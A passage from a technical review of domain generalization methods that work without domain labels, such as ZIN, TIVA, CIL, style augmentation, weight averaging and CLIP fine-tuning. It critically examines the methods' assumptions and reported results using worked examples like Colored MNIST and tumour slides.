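ZIN trains a small network $\rho$ that receives only the auxiliary variable $z$ and returns $K$ shares that add up to 1. A slide from March 2019 might belong 70% to environment 1 and 30% to environment 2. All slides with the same date get the same shares, whatever they look like. The loss in environment $k$ weights each example by its share,

$$R_k(w,\phi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \rho_k(z_i)\,\ell\big(w(\phi(x_i)),y_i\big),$$

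and the full objective is

$$\min_{w,\phi}\;\max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\;R(w,\phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^K\big[R_k(w,\phi)-R_k(w_k,\phi)\big].$$

Here $w$ is a classifier for all the data, and $w_k$ is a classifier for environment $k$ only. If the features have the same relation to the label in every environment, $w_k$ cannot improve on $w$ and the bracket is zero. If a purple tint predicts tumours better on recent slides than on old ones, a separate classifier for recent slides has a lower loss on them than $w$, and the bracket is positive. The maximization is a search for the division of the dates that makes this improvement largest, and the minimization is a search for features that allow little improvement under any division.

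This objective is hard to optimize, so Lin and colleagues replace the bracket with a squared gradient, much as IRMv1 does, and train in two stages. In the first, they train the classifier on the pooled data while training $\rho$ to maximize the penalty. In the second, they fix $\rho$ and train the classifier with the penalty. They use two environments by default and found that the number has little effect.

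### The two conditions

The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X)$ measures how uncertain the label remains once $X$ is known. It is also the lowest cross-entropy loss a classifier can achieve using $X$. ZIN needs an auxiliary variable $Z$ that satisfies two conditions.

First, $Z$ must add nothing about the label once the invariant features $X_v$ are known:

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho.$$

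Second, $Z$ must expose every spurious feature. For each spurious feature $X_s^k$ there must be some division of $Z$ into environments under which its relation to the label changes:

$$H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho.$$

In CMNIST, the recorded environment satisfies both. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in each environment, so the environment adds no information about the label once the shape is known. When colour is known instead, adding the environment lowers the label's entropy from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. This drop is small, so the weight $\lambda$ has to be large. Shape and colour together leave 0.51 bits of uncertainty about the label and shape alone leaves 0.81, so ZIN selects shape alone only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.

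Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for ZIN to select exactly the invariant features. They also prove that both are necessary. If the first fails, ZIN discards some invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps some spurious ones.

The proof covers the case where each input is either an invariant or a spurious feature. If the inputs are linear mixtures of the two, the guarantee also requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $r$ the number that the model keeps. With $d=20$ and $r=4$, that is at least 22 environments, compared with two in the experiments.

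Two environments can be too few even without mixing. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives two-feature examples where two different feature sets both look invariant across two environments, and deciding between them requires a third. Splitting the data into shorter date ranges can supply that third environment only if something else changed during the period.

### Why the inputs and labels cannot serve as metadata

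A developer without metadata might let $\rho$ read the inputs and labels instead. In theory this undoes the method. With two classes, $\rho$ can put every tumour in environment 1 and every healthy sample in environment 2. A classifier that always answers "tumour" is then perfect in environment 1, whatever features it receives. The largest possible penalty for any features is therefore $H(Y\mid\phi(X))$, and the objective becomes

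$$(1+\lambda)\,H(Y\mid\phi(X)),$$

which is the pooled loss multiplied by a constant. Lin and colleagues show that the first condition also fails if each example gets its own weight, as in EIIL.

Metadata that is a cause or an effect of the label fails as a substitute for the partition for a similar reason. A record of chemotherapy is an effect of a tumour diagnosis. Among slides with equally abnormal nuclei, those from patients who later had chemotherapy are more likely to show tumours, so splitting by this record would make the relationship between nuclei and tumours look unstable. The patient's age is closer to a cause, but splitting by age creates the same problem if, among slides that look alike, those from older patients are more likely to show tumours.

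Lin and colleagues tested several choices on artificial data spread over a square map. The invariant feature agreed with the label 80% of the time everywhere. The spurious feature agreed 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other, so its reliability depended only on the second coordinate.

| Input to $\rho$ | Condition that fails | Average test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
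| Both coordinates | None | 78.80 | 77.25 |
| Second coordinate | None | 78.79 | 77.21 |
| First coordinate | Second | 56.30 | 16.84 |
| Inputs | First | 59.85 | 25.99 |
| Inputs and labels | First | 71.09 | 58.85 |

Pooled training scored 16.60% in the worst test environment, so the first coordinate did not help, as the theory predicts. Inputs and labels worked much better than the theory suggests, probably because the two-stage training splits the data using a classifier trained on the pool, much as EIIL does. EIIL's worst accuracy in this setting was almost the same, at 58.72%.

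IRM with the four recorded blocks of the map reached 69.97%, less than ZIN reached with the coordinates. The map had two pairs of identical blocks, and ZIN merged the identical ones. In similar experiments where the spurious feature changed over time, EIIL's effect on worst accuracy ranged from a gain of 52 points to a loss of 41. ZIN, given the time of each example, stayed within 0.7 points of IRM with the true partition.

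### Land cover, smiles and house prices

The first task with real data was to classify land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements over time. The training data came from outside Africa and the test data from Africa. ZIN classified 66.06% of the African locations correctly when it used latitude and longitude as the auxiliary variable, compared with 58.31% for pooled training. It scored 62.50% when it used six climate variables instead. EIIL scored 64.79%, achieving most of ZIN's best gain over pooled training without any metadata.

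Lin and colleagues attribute the lower score for climate to a violation of the first condition, since climate helps predict land cover. That seems right, but location probably violates the condition too, since it largely determines climate. Perhaps location does less damage because a small network with two outputs cannot extract much climate information from two coordinates. Climate did even worse as an ordinary input to pooled training, lowering accuracy in Africa to 54.78%.

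The second task was to recognize smiling in CelebA photographs, selected so that most of the women smiled and most of the men did not. Instead of the gender label, ZIN received up to seven other annotations: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby. Its worst accuracy was 47.62% with one annotation, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven. Pooled training scored 47.58%, and IRM scored 75.03% with gender as the partition.

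Lin and colleagues conclude that more auxiliary information helps. The particular annotations may matter more than their number, because blond hair predicts gender much better than eyeglasses do. High cheekbones are a questionable choice, because smiling lifts the cheeks and the annotation may therefore be partly an effect of the label. Annotating seven attributes of each face also takes human labour, and anyone who can do it could label gender as well, so the experiment is most relevant to cases where nobody has guessed which attribute is spurious.

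The third task was to predict house prices from 17 variables. The training houses were built between 1900 and 1950, and the test houses between 1950 and 2000. Prices were normalized within each year of construction. This helps with the first condition because the year alone then gives little information about the price. The table shows the mean squared error.

| Method | Partition | Average test error | Worst test error |
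|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | None | 0.476 | 0.670 |
| IRM | Five ten-year bins | 0.446 | 0.682 |
| Group DRO | Five ten-year bins | 0.689 | 1.005 |
| EIIL | Inferred from mistakes | 0.963 | 1.391 |
| HRM | Inferred by clustering | 0.462 | 0.572 |
| ZIN | Learned from the year | 0.334 | 0.482 |

The learned partition beat the hand-made one by a wide margin, although IRM and ZIN use closely related penalties. The ten-year bins are arbitrary, and each contains only a fifth of the data. Lin and colleagues also gave the year to EIIL and HRM as an extra input and report that it did not help. That is only partly true for HRM, whose worst error rose slightly but whose average error fell from 0.462 to 0.422.

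### Searching the inputs for an auxiliary variable

TIVA, the method of Tan and colleagues, is designed to work without a hand-chosen $Z$. It searches the inputs for features $u(X)$ that are independent of the label, then trains much like ZIN, with $u(X)$ in place of $Z$.

The argument for this uses a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Tan and colleagues assume that the data obey two standard rules. Under the Markov property, once a variable's direct causes are known, it is independent of everything except its effects. Under faithfulness, the only independences are those the graph implies, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. If a feature is independent of the label, then by faithfulness it can't be an effect of the label. By the Markov property, it therefore adds no information about the label once the direct causes $X_v$ are known, which is ZIN's first condition.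 A team can test whether a feature is independent of the label, whereas ZIN's condition involves the unknown $X_v$.

A feature used in place of a partition must carry information about the spurious features as well as being independent of the label. When Tan and colleagues replaced the useful variable with random noise, which is also independent of the label, TIVA did no better than pooled training.

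The argument has a gap when $u$ can combine several inputs. In CMNIST, shape and colour are each correlated with the label, but whether they match each other is independent of it. They match in 67.5% of images of either class. Where they match, each agrees with the label 94% of the time. Where they don't, shape agrees 35% of the time and colour 65%. Splitting the data by whether they match therefore makes both features look unstable, shape more so than colour. The same is true in MCOLOR, because the pooled data are identical. Faithfulness doesn't exclude this case, because it concerns the variables in the graph and not every function of them.

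One version of TIVA selects individual inputs, which avoids the problem of combinations. The other trains a network to extract label-independent features, and could in principle find the matching rule. Both did better than ZIN on African land cover, where each scored about 68.3%, and on house prices, where the average error was 0.305 with extracted features and 0.328 with selected inputs. On CelebA, where TIVA had only the images, worst accuracy was 60.32% with extracted features but 45.67% with selected inputs, which was below pooled training.

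Despite its title, *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* used some inputs that contained domain information, including latitude and longitude in the land-cover data and time in the artificial data. TIVA had to find these variables, which is an advance on having a person identify them, but a dataset without them would be harder. Tan and colleagues tuned the settings by grid search but did not state which data they used to choose them, so the test domains may have influenced the choice.

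TIVA can considerably reduce accuracy on familiar data. In one artificial test where the invariant feature was 90% reliable, it lowered accuracy from 96.7% to 90.4% in the environment where the spurious feature was almost always right, but raised it from 22.7% to 69.7% where that feature was most misleading. When the invariant feature was 99.9% reliable, TIVA caused no such loss.

### Using the similarity between domains

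Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Domain Generalization with Domain Relations*, use metadata to decide which training domains a new domain resembles. Their method, D3G, trains one network with a separate output layer, or head, for each training domain. For an input $x$ from a new domain $t$, it averages the heads' predictions,

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_d a_{dt}\,f^{(d)}(x)}{\sum_d a_{dt}},$$

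where $a_{dt}$ is the similarity between domains $d$ and $t$. The similarity is a weighted sum of a fixed part, such as geographical proximity, and a part that a small network learns from the metadata. During training, an extra loss asks the other heads, weighted in the same way, to predict each domain's labels too. This helps domains with few examples.

D3G does not search for invariant features, so if a purple tint is informative in nearby hospitals, D3G can use the tint there. This helps when the neighbours are alike. On an artificial dataset with 15 domains, D3G scored 77.5%, compared with 44.0% for pooled training, but it failed on test domains with no close neighbours in training.

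The table shows worst-region accuracy on satellite images of buildings and land use (FMoW), and area under the ROC curve for predicting whether a molecule binds to a protein, with each protein as a domain. All methods received the metadata as input.

| Method | FMoW, Asia | FMoW, worldwide | Proteins, first subset | Proteins, second subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 26.05 | 34.87 | 74.11 | 71.91 |
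| D3G, all heads weighted equally | 26.93 | 35.32 | 76.17 | 73.38 |
| D3G, fixed similarity | 27.43 | 39.37 | 77.66 | 76.59 |
| D3G, learned similarity | 21.18 | 36.41 | 77.09 | 75.57 |
| D3G, both | 28.12 | 39.47 | 78.67 | 77.24 |

Similarity accounts for most of the gain on the worldwide images, but on the first protein subset, nearly half of the gain remains when all heads have equal weight. Yao and colleagues write that using learned similarity alone is worse than using none, but this is true only for Asia.

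D3G needs the domain of every training and test example, so it doesn't replace a lost partition. It suits a team that still has the partition, or can rebuild it from a field such as country, and also knows something about how the domains are related.

### When the domain index is continuous

To use IRM or V-REx with a date or an age, a team has to divide the values into bins. Wide bins can hide changes within them. If the tint becomes more reliable every spring and less reliable every autumn, yearly bins all look the same.

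Narrow bins have a different problem, sampling noise, which *Continuous Invariance Learning* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) analyses for V-REx. With a fixed number of examples $n$, the part of the penalty due to real differences grows in proportion to the number of domains, while the part due to sampling noise grows with the square of that number. In a simplified model, V-REx can select the spurious feature with probability at least one quarter once the number of domains is of order $\sqrt n$.

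For example, suppose that each recorded environment in CMNIST is divided into small domains of $m$ images and that the risk is the error rate. The expected variance between domains is $0.0025+0.125/m$ for a classifier that uses colour, where the first term comes from the real difference between environments, and $0.1875/m$ for one that uses shape. The shape classifier makes more errors, so its error rate is noisier. When $m$ is below 25, its variance is the higher of the two, and V-REx favours colour. In the paper's experiment, dividing 50,000 images into 1,024 domains reduced accuracy to 51.7% for V-REx and 50.4% for IRMv1, close to guessing.

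Their alternative, CIL (continuous invariance learning), reverses the prediction. Instead of comparing how well the features predict the label at different times, it compares how well they predict the time $t$ with and without the label:

$$\mathbb E\big[(h(\phi(x))-t)^2\big]-\mathbb E\big[(g(\phi(x),y)-t)^2\big].$$

Both $h$ and $g$ predict the time from the features, but only $g$ also receives the label. If the features are invariant, the label doesn't improve the prediction, and the difference between the two losses is zero. In CMNIST, call the environments times 1 and 2. Images whose colour agrees with their label have an average time of 1.53, and those whose colour disagrees have an average of 1.33, so colour and label together help predict the time. For shape, both averages are 1.5. Every example helps to estimate these averages, even if no two have the same time. On the version of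 CMNIST with 1,024 domains, CIL scored 67.2%.

The penalty only detects a change in the average time. If colour agreed with the label more often in the middle of a period than at its beginning and end, the average time could be the same for images where colour and label agree as for images where they don't, and CIL would treat colour as invariant. Since $t$ can be a vector, adding $t^2$ as a second component should fix this case.

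CIL also did better than its competitors on real data. One task was to predict whether processor use on Alipay's servers would exceed 13%, with the minute of the day as the index. On the hours from 10:00 to 15:00, which were not in the training data, CIL scored 71.29%, compared with 57.38% for pooled training and 66.49% for IRMv1 with hourly bins. In predicting whether a house cost more than the average for its year, CIL scored 79.29% and pooled training 73.94%. CIL's results were weaker on a continuous version of Colored MNIST, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 57% to 60%, with standard deviations of seven to nine points.

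*Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin and Deka, 2022) introduces CIRCE, a penalty that makes the features independent of a continuous distractor, such as time, given the label. CIRCE needs only one regression from the label to the distractor, fitted before training. During training, it penalizes any dependence between the features and the regression's residuals.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose 80% of tumour slides and 20% of healthy slides have abnormal nuclei, and a new screening programme lowers the share of tumour slides from 50% to 10%. The probability that an abnormal slide shows a tumour then falls from 80% to 31%. CIL would penalize the use of nuclei, and the date would violate ZIN's first condition. CIRCE's requirement still holds, because tumours look the same as before. CIRCE is the better choice when the label causes the appearance and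 the label's frequency changes.

### Predicting how the model should change

Temporal domain generalization uses dates to follow a trend and try to predict changes that an invariant classifier would ignore. *FreKoo++* (2026) defines the continuous version as learning from training domains with irregularly spaced timestamps to generate the parameters $\theta(t)$ of a model for any future time $t$.

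*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) proposes such a method, LoTiC, for large pretrained networks. LoTiC adapts the network by adding a small set of parameters, and only a compact core of them changes over time. In the paper's controlled tests, each domain is a copy of the data rotated 18 degrees further than the last. LoTiC trains on the first 15 domains and predicts the last five. Its accuracy on those five exceeds 97% for two interlocking half-moons of points, and its error on handwritten digits is less than half that of the best competitor. One competitor, Koodos-LoRA, fits the training domains just as well and remains accurate one step ahead, but not further.

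A steady rotation is one of the easiest trends to extrapolate, but an abrupt change, such as the online retailer's first "buy one, get two free" campaign, has no trend leading up to it.

### Can a practitioner check the conditions?

ZIN's first condition can't be tested directly, because it involves the invariant features that the team is trying to find. Adding $Z$ to all the inputs can improve prediction whether or not $Z$ is valid, so checking for an improvement can't replace a direct test. In CMNIST, the environment is a valid choice of $Z$, and it helps predict the label when shape and colour are both known, because it indicates how reliable the colour is. An invalid variable, such as a record of chemotherapy, also improves prediction.

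*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) checks constructed environments with two measurements. The first is the mutual information between the environment and the single most informative input. It must be at least 0.05 nats, and is between 0.396 and 0.626 for the paper's environments. The second tests whether a classifier's predictions from the inputs account for the association between environment and label.

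These checks are easy to run, but they can reject a partition that works or accept one that doesn't. In CMNIST, both colours and both shapes are equally common in each environment, so the first measurement is zero and the check would wrongly reject the partition. The second measurement uses all the inputs together, so the environments still pass if the association depends on the purple tint and not the nuclei.

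The second condition is no easier, since it requires a list of the spurious features. Tan and colleagues estimated it on artificial data where they had such a list and reported values of up to 1.31. With two classes, the true value can't exceed 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so these estimates must partly reflect the errors of the networks that produced them.

Choosing which metadata to use depends mostly on knowing how the data arose. A pathologist can say whether a slide's date affects the diagnosis other than through what the slide shows, and a laboratory manager can say whether the scanners or stains changed during the period. If the hospital whose scanner tints images purple always treated the most tumour cases and never replaced the scanner, dividing the images by date will not reveal that the link between tint and tumours is spurious. Dividing them by the scanner's serial number might, if the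 image files still contain it.

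## Training that uses no domains at all

A team whose image files contain no dates, coordinates or serial numbers can train without dividing its data into domains. It can alter the images, average the network's weights over the course of training, or start from a network that someone else trained on a far broader collection. The theorem of Lin and colleagues still applies, so none of these methods can succeed on both CMNIST and MCOLOR without outside information. These methods therefore all add an assumption or more data, though the papers that propose them rarely describe them that way.

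### Restyling the training images

Style augmentation repaints each training image in a different style and keeps its label. A common way to do this, adaptive instance normalization, uses the same channel statistics that Matsuura and Harada cluster. Let $x$ be the values in one channel of an early layer for the training image, $s$ the values for a picture that supplies the style, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation over the channel's grid. The method replaces $x$ with

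$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(s),$$

and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

Suppose a team gives every tissue image a random tint. Purple then agrees with the diagnosis only half of the time, so it no longer helps the network predict the diagnosis. The team doesn't need to know which hospital an image came from, but it has decided in advance that colour is spurious. Recolouring the digits at random would leave shape as the only useful feature, which would help on CMNIST but fail on MCOLOR.

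In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization*, Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues (2026) tested which styles to use. They trained networks on computer-generated street scenes to assign each pixel to one of 19 classes, then tested them on three collections of real street photographs. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the classes and scaled so that 100 is a perfect match.

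The number of styles mattered most. Earlier studies had used as few as 8 or 15. With 15 styles, restyling was hardly better than random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, which take far less work, but with 10,000 paintings it was clearly better. Simple, moderately complex and very complex paintings gave almost identical scores (32.10, 32.17 and 32.21). Paintings also worked better than styles from the real test photographs, even though those styles should bring the training images closer to the test images. Eisenhardt and colleagues suggest that variety matters more than realism.

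Their recipe, StyleMixDG, restyles each image several times, mixes in 20% original images and adds the random colour changes.

| Network | No augmentation | Colour changes only | StyleMixDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 31.46 | 37.89 | 40.68 |
| DeiT-S, a vision transformer | 35.14 | 36.45 | 40.00 |

Colour changes alone provide 6.4 of the 9.2 points for the ResNet but only 1.3 of the 4.9 for the transformer, so a team using the ResNet could reasonably make only colour changes. Methods that also change the network or the loss can score higher. With a larger ResNet, one such method, DIDEX, scores 47.50, compared with 41.41 for StyleMixDG. Eisenhardt and colleagues compared their design choices on the same three test collections they used for the final scores, so those scores are probably a little too high.

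Restyling works with a single source domain, and so do two related approaches. Adversarial augmentation changes images in ways that raise the model's loss, while other methods alter the style statistics directly. According to *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, neither approach can produce styles that are far from the source, so the paper generates new images with a text-to-image model. The extra variety comes from that model's training data.

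*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) builds surrogate domains with ordinary image operations. One set of operations might blur every source image, and another might change its colours. Each surrogate domain contains a version of the same images, so tumours are equally common in all of them. This avoids the problem of the two hospitals with different tumour rates, where correct domain labels made alignment harmful. But the surrogate domains differ only in ways that a programmer thought to include, and image operations can't easily imitate a hospital that treats different patients.

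### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging leaves the images alone. If $\theta_t$ are the network's weights at step $t$, *SelfReg* (2021) gives the average as

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\theta_{m+ic},$$

where $m$ is the step at which averaging starts and $c$ is the number of steps between snapshots. The result is one network, so predictions take no longer than before.

The usual explanation is that averaging finds a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Suppose the best value of some weight is 0 for the training domains and 0.2 for a new one, and the loss rises by $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ at a distance $\theta$ from its minimum. The shift then adds 2 to the loss in the new domain if the minimum is sharp, with $h=100$, but only 0.1 if it is flat, with $h=5$. With a high learning rate, training keeps jumping between the sides of a valley,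 and the average of snapshots from both sides is close to the bottom.

*SWAD* (2021) argues that flat minima improve domain generalization, and reports that plain weight averaging finds flatter minima than SAM (sharpness-aware minimization), an optimizer that searches for them directly. Its method averages weight snapshots taken far more often, and uses the validation loss to decide when to start and stop. That loss can be computed on images held out from the pooled data, so it needs no domain labels.

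In Thomas and colleagues' tests, SWAD improved pooled training by 1.3 points more than it improved their clustering method. *Domain Agnostic Conditional Invariant Predictions for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Pan and Shi, 2024) reports results for SAGM (sharpness-aware gradient matching), a later method that is also designed to find flat minima. SAGM averages 72.8% over PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, compared with 71.2% for pooled training and 73.1% for CORAL, which uses domain labels.

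A network at a flat minimum can still rely on the wrong feature. If every snapshot of a network uses the purple tint, their average will too. Moving to a hospital where the tint has the opposite meaning is not a small shift like the one in the example.

### Comparing subsets with the whole

Wang, Pan and Shi propose a penalty that looks like those of CORAL or V-REx but works with any subset of the data. For a model $f$ and a subset $D_i$ of the source data $D_s$, they define the discriminant risk as

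$$\varepsilon^{f}_{D_i}=\int\big|P^{f}_{D_i}(\hat y)-P^{f}_{D_s}(\hat y)\big|\,dx,$$

the difference between the model's predictions on the subset and on all the data. A model with a low discriminant risk predicts each class in much the same proportions whichever images it receives. They prove an upper bound on this quantity in a new domain, but one term of the bound is the distance to that domain, which nobody can measure in advance. A low value also doesn't imply accuracy, because a model that gives the same answer for every image has a discriminant risk of zero.

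In practice, the subsets are the images of one class in an ordinary random batch. The method keeps a running average $m_Y$ of the predictions for class $Y$ and penalizes the difference between $m_Y$ and the batch's average prediction $\bar y_Y$. Random batches all come from the same mixture, so this difference is sampling noise, as it was for shuffled domain labels. Penalizing it favours invariant features only under the added assumption that they vary less within a class than spurious ones. This is plausible for PACS, where the outlines of dogs vary less than their colours and backgrounds.

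The assumption is false for CMNIST. On subsets of $m$ images from one class, a colour classifier's accuracy has variance $0.85\times0.15/m=0.1275/m$, and a shape classifier's has variance $0.75\times0.25/m=0.1875/m$. The penalty therefore favours colour, the spurious feature.

There is also something odd about the published settings. The running average follows

$$m_Y^{t}=(1-\beta)\,m_Y^{t-1}+\beta\,\bar y_Y^{t},$$

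with $\beta=0.95$. The new average is then 95% the current batch, and the algorithm compares it with that same batch, so only a twentieth of the difference from the earlier average remains. The code may well use the weight the other way round.

The penalty alone barely improves on pooled training, raising the score on PACS from 80.5% to 80.6%. The method also replaces the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which draws its weights at random from a learned distribution and averages the predictions. That layer alone gives 81.4%, and both together give 82.6%. The 1.2-point difference may be due to the penalty, but the standard deviations range from 0.4 to 1.3 points.

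The full method averages 73.9% over the three datasets, higher than pooled training and CORAL. Wang, Pan and Shi chose among trained models by accuracy on merged validation data, without domain labels. But they tuned their own method's settings on PACS and left the competing methods at default values, and they do not say which PACS images they used for tuning.

### Starting from a large pretrained model

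The most common way to do without a partition is now to start from a large pretrained network. The usual example is CLIP, which learned to match images to captions from the web. Broad pretraining can plausibly substitute for many domains, because the number of domains matters more than the number of images in the 2011 error bound, and a web collection draws on far more cameras, artists and publishers than any benchmark does. The bound doesn't strictly apply, because matching captions is a different task from classifying tumours. Still, captions include many kinds of details, so a network that learns to match them should preserve a lot of information about each image. Vuong and colleagues' necessary condition requires a classifier's features to preserve the causal part of that information.

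CLIP's training data may also contain some domain labels. A caption such as "a pencil sketch of a dog" names the style as well as the class, much as a metadata field would. But this may not matter much, since Fang and colleagues earlier attributed CLIP's robustness to the mix of training images rather than the captions.

The same breadth makes the benchmarks hard to interpret. A network trained only on photographs has generalized to a new domain if it recognises a sketch, but CLIP may have seen many sketches in training. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images in the same style. Some of the same researchers had earlier removed near-copies and found that CLIP still did well.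 But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and other depictions with simplified textures.

To remove the whole domain, they first had to partition a dataset that had no existing partition. They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort about 200 million more. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They then trained CLIP from scratch on several collections of 57 million images each. The table shows percent accuracy on test sets from which they had also removed images of the wrong kind.

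| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Models trained without renditions are less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained on random web images. The ratio was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photographs of the same kind would probably not close the gap. But the largest collections contain billions of images, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale. The classifier was tuned to be right about 98% of the time, so the natural set may still contain up to about a million other images, and the true gap may be slightly larger.

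The test sets were contaminated too. The model trained only on natural images scored 21.98% on renditions in the original test sets, about four points higher than in the cleaned ones.

These inflated scores are misleading evidence about unseen domains, but they may accurately predict performance for a team that wants to classify sketches. A team classifying the sixth hospital's slides needs to know whether the pretraining data included anything like them, and a high score on PACS does not show this.

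### What fine-tuning does to distant datasets

Looking for a harder test, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, about 1.3 million mostly natural photographs. They then measured its accuracy on 33 other datasets, which they ranked by distance from ImageNet. The distance is the average of two scores. The first measures how unusual the images are for the network. The second is the probability CLIP assigns to the dataset's own class names when ImageNet's class names are also options.

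Fine-tuning helped less on datasets further from ImageNet, with a correlation of $-0.756$ between distance and improvement. On the most distant datasets, every method that retrained the whole network did worse than the original CLIP. Methods that changed only a few parameters, such as CoOp and CLIP-Adapter, did best there, with gains of around 1% to 2%.

Much of the loss seems to come from testing on classes other than the ImageNet classes used in training, rather than from unfamiliar image styles. The class-name score has a correlation of $-0.608$ with the improvement, while the image score alone has one of only $-0.099$. A new hospital with the same diagnoses would be a milder test in this respect.

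Son and colleagues propose CLIP-DCA, which doesn't try to erase domain information from the network. They argue that DANN does this and so destroys useful knowledge from pretraining. CLIP-DCA instead adds a second output layer for the domain, and trains the class output to be separate from it. If $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the class and domain outputs for image $i$, scaled to length 1, the penalty is

$$\sum_i (u_i\cdot v_i)^2,$$

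which is zero when the two are perpendicular for every image.

ImageNet has no domain labels, so CLIP-DCA creates its own domains. A language model that can also process images lists 512 styles, such as pixel art, and an image generator produces eight pictures in each. The language model describes each style, and the domain output learns to match these descriptions. Only the generated images need domain labels, and each comes with one.

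The class output can still contain information about the domain when the two outputs are perpendicular. For example, suppose the class output is $(\pm1,0)$ and the domain output is $(0,\pm1)$, with both signs depending on the style. The outputs are always perpendicular, yet the class output reveals the style completely. The separation still seems to help in practice. In a version of the test described next, adding style descriptions alone raised average accuracy from 49.0% to 49.1%, adding the penalty raised it to 50.8%, and also giving the text side of CLIP information about style raised it to 52.1%.

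To get closer to testing on unseen data, Son and colleagues made CLIP partly forget DomainNet by training it until a classifier could not tell DomainNet images from random noise. Forgetting the images is a crude substitute for never having seen them. Accuracy on quick drawings fell from 12.1% to 0.3%, but it also fell on DomainNet's ordinary photographs, from 80.5% to 73.3%. They then fine-tuned the weakened network on either ImageNet alone or ImageNet plus 595,000 captioned web images. The table shows average accuracy over the 33 datasets.

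| Fine-tuning data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | DANN | CLIP-DCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 45.5 | 43.6 | 42.5 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet and captioned images | 45.5 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 52.1 |

CLIP-DCA leads ordinary fine-tuning by 5.0 points in the first row and 3.1 in the second. The captioned images alone add 5.4 points to ordinary fine-tuning, more than CLIP-DCA adds in either row. A team with limited time might therefore look for more varied data before trying CLIP-DCA.

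The paper's main comparison exaggerates CLIP-DCA's lead over ordinary fine-tuning. On ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, it lists 62.2% for CLIP-DCA trained with the captioned images and 52.6% for fine-tuning without them, a lead of 9.6 points. When both methods use the same data, the lead is 4.7 points with the captioned images and 7.7 without them.

Results with the weakened network also show a limit of weight averaging. Wise-FT, which averages the fine-tuned network's weights with those of the original CLIP, beat ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet itself (72.9% against 69.8%) but did worse on ImageNet-R (43.0% against 52.6%). Averaging presumably helps more when the original network already handles the new domain.

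### Using a pretrained model without any training

*Zero-Shot Domain Generalisation via Prompt-Driven Feature Refinement* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-shot domain generalization, which allows no source images, no target images and no training. A team with no usable slides of its own would have to work this way. CLIP can already classify in this setting by comparing an image with a sentence for each class, and Li and colleagues used it this way as a baseline.

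The proposed method, Prefer, tries to find out which of CLIP's features are stable. A language model lists visual domains, such as sketch, infographic or on grass, and describes each class in each of them. CLIP turns the descriptions into lists of numbers. Let $f_i$ be the $i$-th number for the plain description ("a photo of a cat") and $f_{i,d}$ the same number for the description in domain $d$. Each position gets the score

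$$s_i=\Big(\sum_d f_i\,f_{i,d}\Big)\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{Var}_d(f_{i,d})\big).$$

The first factor is large if the number matches the plain description across domains, and the second is meant to penalize numbers that vary. For each class, Prefer keeps only the highest-scoring positions. It finds the cutoff from the shape of the score curve, so it needs no validation data.

Qiao and colleagues report consistent improvements on standard benchmarks, but the variance probably contributes little to them. Each list has Euclidean length 1, so with 512 numbers, as in common versions of CLIP, the average squared value is 1/512, or about 0.002. The average variance cannot exceed that, and $\exp(-0.002)$ is 0.998. Unless the code rescales the variances, the ranking depends almost entirely on the first factor.

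Prefer also depends on someone being able to describe the shift in words. A language model will readily generate descriptions of sketches and night scenes, but it is less likely to generate one of a particular laboratory's stain. Even with that description, CLIP may not represent the stain's appearance accurately.

### When class labels are scarce too

Some researchers remove the class labels instead. *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced a setting in which a network trains first on pairs $(x_i,d_i)$ of images and domain labels, then on a smaller set with class labels. "Unsupervised" refers only to the missing class labels in the first stage, and the method still needs domain labels, which a team with merged data lacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that domain labels are easy to obtain because they only record where an image came from. This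 is true of an archive of undiagnosed slides that still have their hospital names.

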